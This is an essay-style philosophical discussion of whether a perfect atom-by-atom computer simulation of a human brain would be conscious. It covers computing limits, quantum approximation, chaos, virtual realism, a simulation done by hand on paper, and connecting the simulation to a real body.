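Future computers could be much faster. Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* cites a design for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹ operations a second, and a rough estimate of 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Even the planet-mass computer would take ten seconds to simulate one second of a brain atom by atom.

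Adding processors doesn't solve the speed problem, because each step needs the results of the one before. To keep up with a living brain, the computer would have to finish every step in a femtosecond. A fast modern processor takes about 200,000 femtoseconds per cycle, so even if each step took only one cycle, one simulated second would take more than two days. Light travels only 0.3 micrometres in a femtosecond, so the processors would have almost no time to exchange results. This limit is as serious for one neuron as for a whole brain, and it is a stronger reason than size to rule out atom-by-atom chips for Chalmers's surgeon.

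The largest atomic simulations still contain fewer atoms than a neuron. In 2019 a team led by Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a gene using a billion atoms, about a millionth of the number in a neuron. Another team reported simulating 20 trillion atoms that year, but these atoms were simple and didn't form molecules. Simulations of this size cover very short times. In 2010 D. E. Shaw Research used a specially built computer to simulate one millisecond, about as long as a spike, but only for a small protein in water, with fewer than 20,000 atoms.

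Simplified models get much further. Cosmos' *Can cellular biology be simulated?* describes a model of a bacterium that researchers had stripped of all but its most necessary genes. The model follows the cell's chemical reactions without tracking every atom, so a computer can simulate 20 minutes of the cell's life in 8 to 10 hours, only 24 to 30 times slower than real time.

### Quantum mechanics and chaos

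The figure of 10⁴³ assumes simplified physics, in which atoms behave like charged balls joined by springs. In the standard version, the springs can't break and new ones can't form. A brain simulated this way would have all its atoms but couldn't burn glucose or split ATP, so it wouldn't have even a simulated metabolism. To include chemical reactions, the program needs to model electrons, which obey quantum mechanics.

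An exact quantum calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of particles grows. If 300 particles can each be in one of two states, a classical description lists the state of each particle, but a quantum description needs a number for every combination of states. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Chemists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory tracks the density of electrons at each point in space, which is far less information than the full list of combinations. In practice, it has to estimate part of the electrons' energy, so it can get weak attractions and reaction speeds wrong. Quantum Monte Carlo methods sample the combinations at random, which leaves statistical errors. *Two flavors of computational functionalism* assumes that the computation needed for both methods grows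 with the cube of the number of particles, which means about 10⁷⁸ operations at every step for 10²⁶ atoms. A neural network trained on such calculations can predict the forces with less computation, but it may be wrong about situations unlike those in its training. McLean thinks a quantum computer might need only about twice as much work for twice as many atoms, if anyone could build a big enough one.

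A simulation of every atom may therefore still be imperfect. Any version that could run in practice would have to approximate the physics, and a critic could reasonably ask whether the approximation left out something that mattered.

Chaos causes a different problem, because small errors in the atoms' positions grow quickly. Suppose that an error doubles every picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds), which is a plausible rate for molecules in a liquid. An initial error of one part in 10¹⁵ would then become as large as the quantity itself in about 50 picoseconds. Each doubling uses up a binary digit of precision, and a second allows a trillion doublings, so predicting where the atoms will be after one second would take a trillion correct binary digits for every starting position. No scanner could supply them, and quantum mechanics doesn't allow a particle's position and speed to both be that exact. Many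 quantum events also appear to be random.

So even a perfect model of the laws of physics would produce a *possible* history of the brain and not the actual one. Much of the difference would average out, since a neuron contains so many atoms, but sometimes a few ion channels determine whether a neuron fires. Before long, the simulation and the person would be thinking about different things.

This divergence isn't a good reason to deny that the simulation is conscious. A physical copy built from real atoms would diverge from the original just as quickly, and nobody thinks that would make the copy unconscious. But the divergence does limit what the theoretical claim can mean. The simulation could have an experience the brain might have had, but it wouldn't reliably have the one the brain goes on to have.

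### What the main positions imply

Suppose somebody could run a perfect atom-by-atom simulation of a brain on a very large but otherwise ordinary computer. Chalmers would expect the simulation to be conscious, since a program that simulates every atom correctly also simulates the neurons correctly.

Critics can accept that the real-atom copy is conscious and still reject the simulation because it "loses the physics", as one commenter on *Time panpsychism and substrate independence* put it. According to integrated information theory, a more detailed simulation gives the computer more to calculate but doesn't make its hardware more integrated. Lerchner would say that any computation, however detailed, needs an interpreter. McLean rejects the theoretical claim for a similar reason. In *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, he says that computation is part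 of how we describe a system, while experience is really there. His confidence in computational functionalism has fallen from about 80% to about 30%.

The case is more complicated for people who think that organisation must be physically built, because the extra detail makes the computer less like a brain in one way. The integrate-and-fire program stored the neuron's voltage as a number in memory. The atom-by-atom program stores only the positions and movements of atoms, so someone would have to calculate the voltage from the positions of the ions. A real neuron's voltage also depends on where the ions are, but it is physically present and a voltmeter can measure it.

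In its physical layout, however, the computer may be *more* like a brain. Programmers usually divide a large atomic simulation by giving each processor a small block of space, and neighbouring processors exchange information about the atoms near their shared boundary. Each simulated neuron would then have its own group of processors and would affect nearby neurons through nearby hardware. This machine fits Shiller's idea of enbrainment better than one that works through a list of neurons with a single processor. But the advantage comes from how the programmers divided the work, and they could divide a much simpler brain model in the same way.

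In a prize-winning essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth restates his case that consciousness depends on life rather than computation. MediaPost quotes his version of the storm comparison, in which a simulated black hole doesn't swallow the Earth. In *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an interview with Seth, O'Connor applies this to the brain. He says that because some neurons interact with metabolism, a complete simulation would have to include it, and perhaps silicon can't really metabolize. A computer can calculate how a cell breaks down glucose without breaking down any glucose.

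In a living neuron, the process that keeps the cell alive is also part of how it works, but a simulated neuron's metabolism does nothing to keep the computer running. If the simulated brain runs out of simulated glucose, its neurons will stop firing and it will die, but the computer will run as well as before. If somebody cuts the computer's power, the simulated brain will stop at once, however much simulated glucose it has.

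An engineer could add a switch that turns off the computer's power whenever the simulated glucose runs out. It would be strange if this switch made the program conscious, and Seth could reply that a switch is not a metabolism. But then having something at stake isn't enough for consciousness, and he has to explain why the chemistry itself matters to experience. He can't rely here on his argument that neurons have too many important details for silicon to copy, because the perfect simulation includes all of them.

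The perfect simulation also forces a choice between the two versions of biological naturalism in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*. Someone who thinks that computers lack an important ability can't easily say the same of a program that reproduces everything a person says, learns and plans. They must deny that such a program is possible, accept that it is conscious, or say that the material matters even when the abilities are the same.

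### Are simulated neurons real?

A defender of simulation might answer that the computer does contain neurons, although they are made of data. In 2017 Chalmers defended virtual realism, the view that virtual objects really exist and that events in virtual reality really happen. He takes virtual objects to be data structures that exist inside a computer and can affect one another. Some digital objects are clearly more than imitations. Conscious Entities' *Dancing pixies* (2009) gives the example of a letter written on a computer and sent as an email attachment, which is a real letter even if nobody ever prints it.

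But unlike a neuron, a letter is defined by its content. Chalmers concedes that virtual properties differ from the physical properties they mirror, so, as *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* points out, a virtual voltage isn't a voltage. Virtual realism could therefore help only if organisation is enough, not if real voltages or a real metabolism are required.

Beisbart (2024), in *Do Computer Simulations Include Digital Artifacts?*, counters that the facts about a simulation often don't determine which objects it contains. A run of the forest-fire program might contain virtual trees or virtual patients, since the same numbers can represent a fire or an infection. He prefers to say that the computer only performs calculations, and that talking about the objects in a simulation is like talking about the characters in a novel. Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, had already argued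 that if Chalmers's virtual objects are real, the galaxies in astronomers' simulations must be real digital objects too, which would mean that an unreasonable number of things exist. This argument is weaker, because computers already contain enormous numbers of files and nobody doubts that those exist.

Simulating every atom makes it less arbitrary which objects we take the numbers to stand for. Many things spread in the way the forest-fire model describes, but very little apart from a brain behaves like 10²⁶ particles with those masses, charges and starting positions. Some other system might still in principle follow the same equations. Ma and Kanai's kind of functionalist can accept this, because their view does not depend on what the numbers stand for. So Beisbart's objection counts against saying that the computer contains neurons, but not against saying that it has a brain's organisation.

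Kohár's doubts about virtual causation are more threatening, since a system in which nothing affects anything else has no causal organisation. Whether simulated neurons affect one another depends on what we mean by a cause. Some philosophers think one event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. Mikula's reader used this standard, and by it a simulated spike can cause another. Others think a cause has to produce its effect through a physical process that connects them, as a moving ball does when it strikes another.

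A process in the computer does connect the simulated neurons, but it runs through the processor and not across a synapse. That is enough for Chalmers, but not for people who require the organisation to be physically built. Simulating atoms instead of neurons doesn't settle the disagreement, because the simulated atoms also affect one another only through the processor.

### Doing the simulation by hand

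If the right calculation is enough for consciousness, a person could in principle produce consciousness with pencil and paper. The Computational Functionalism Debate, a website led by Chris Percy, uses this as an objection to the idea that calculation is enough. If someone spent a thousand years writing out the steps behind one second of your experience, the marks on the paper should produce that second of experience.

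A person who completed one operation every ten seconds would need about 3 × 10³⁶ years to simulate one second of brain activity atom by atom. If each sheet of paper held 100 numbers and weighed 5 grams, the paper needed to record every atom's position and velocity once would weigh about two fifths as much as the Moon.

These figures affect how far we should trust our intuitions, because nobody has any experience of a moon-sized archive that a clerk updates according to the laws of physics. The intuition that a notebook couldn't feel pain may not apply to something that seems so different. One commenter on *Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, which discusses simulating a woman called Simone in pencil, compares relying on common sense here to using it to study atoms or black holes. The warning is reasonable, but it applies equally to anyone who finds it obvious that the archive would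 be conscious.

A functionalist could accept the result or add a condition that the paper fails, such as that the computation must happen quickly enough or within a small enough space. According to the website, such conditions may be hard to justify. Functionalists who accept strange results should also, according to the website, be consistent and not reject panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere, because it sounds weird.

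Vasco, who posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks a calculation done on paper could match what a person says and does but not the internal process that produces it. A reader called Toby thought it stranger to deny that the simulated person would be conscious than to accept it, since all their thoughts and utterances would still be part of the world. Vasco compared the calculation to a table that lists the right response to every input. But such a table contains only inputs and outputs, whereas an atom-by-atom calculation also represents every change in every neuron between input and output. Vasco therefore needs to argue that representing those changes on paper isn't enough.

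Toby also argued that slowness shouldn't matter, because someone travelling close to the speed of light would have slower experiences as measured from Earth. Vasco was right to reply that nothing slows down from the traveller's own point of view, whereas a calculation done on paper is slow even for the person doing it. Toby's example therefore doesn't show that a slow calculation could be conscious.

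The marks on paper resemble the candles that students lit by hand on the chessboard, since a mark does nothing until the clerk reads it. Someone who thinks organisation must be physically built would therefore reject the paper brain, and would reject a computer with one processor for the same reason. It is harder to accept the computer but reject the paper, because one then has to explain why replacing the clerk with a circuit would create the experience. One could say that the computer runs by itself, but it isn't clear why that should matter, since the clerk only follows the rules.

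### Connecting the simulation to a body

The same program could instead receive signals from real eyes and send commands to real muscles. Schwitzgebel's *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* explains why this connection to a body might matter to some functionalists. They can define pain by its concrete effects, as we can define a poison as something that tends to make people ill. By that definition, a state that doesn't tend to cause actual screaming, protest or avoidance isn't pain. A program with no connection to the world only calculates a scream, while one with a body can scream aloud.

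This lets a functionalist deny that an isolated simulation feels pain without claiming that pain requires living tissue. But suppose someone unplugs the program's body and a simulated body immediately takes over, sending exactly the same inputs. Nothing in the simulated brain changes, yet on this view its pain would stop. A completely paralysed person can still be in pain, and poison in a sealed bottle is still poison, because the pain and the poison *would* have their usual effects under other conditions. Likewise, the unplugged program would make a body scream if someone reconnected them. A functionalist who denies that the program feels pain needs a reason to ignore this tendency.

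Speed would also matter again if the simulation controlled a real body, and the computer would have to be close by. Light takes almost half a second to cross a planet the size of Jupiter, so a computer that big would be too slow to catch a ball even if its calculations took no time. A perfect simulation of a brain could control a real body only if the body and its surroundings moved extremely slowly.

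McLean describes a different difficulty that the transducers create at the scale of one neuron in *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*. A perfect replacement chip would have to detect every kind of transmitter at every point on its surface and release transmitters of its own. To avoid running out, it would have to make new ones from the molecules it took in. But if those reactions happen inside the chip, engineers no longer need to simulate them. As they replaced more of the simulated chemistry with real chemistry, the chip would become more like a cell. McLean suspects that only another neuron may be able to do everything a neuron does.
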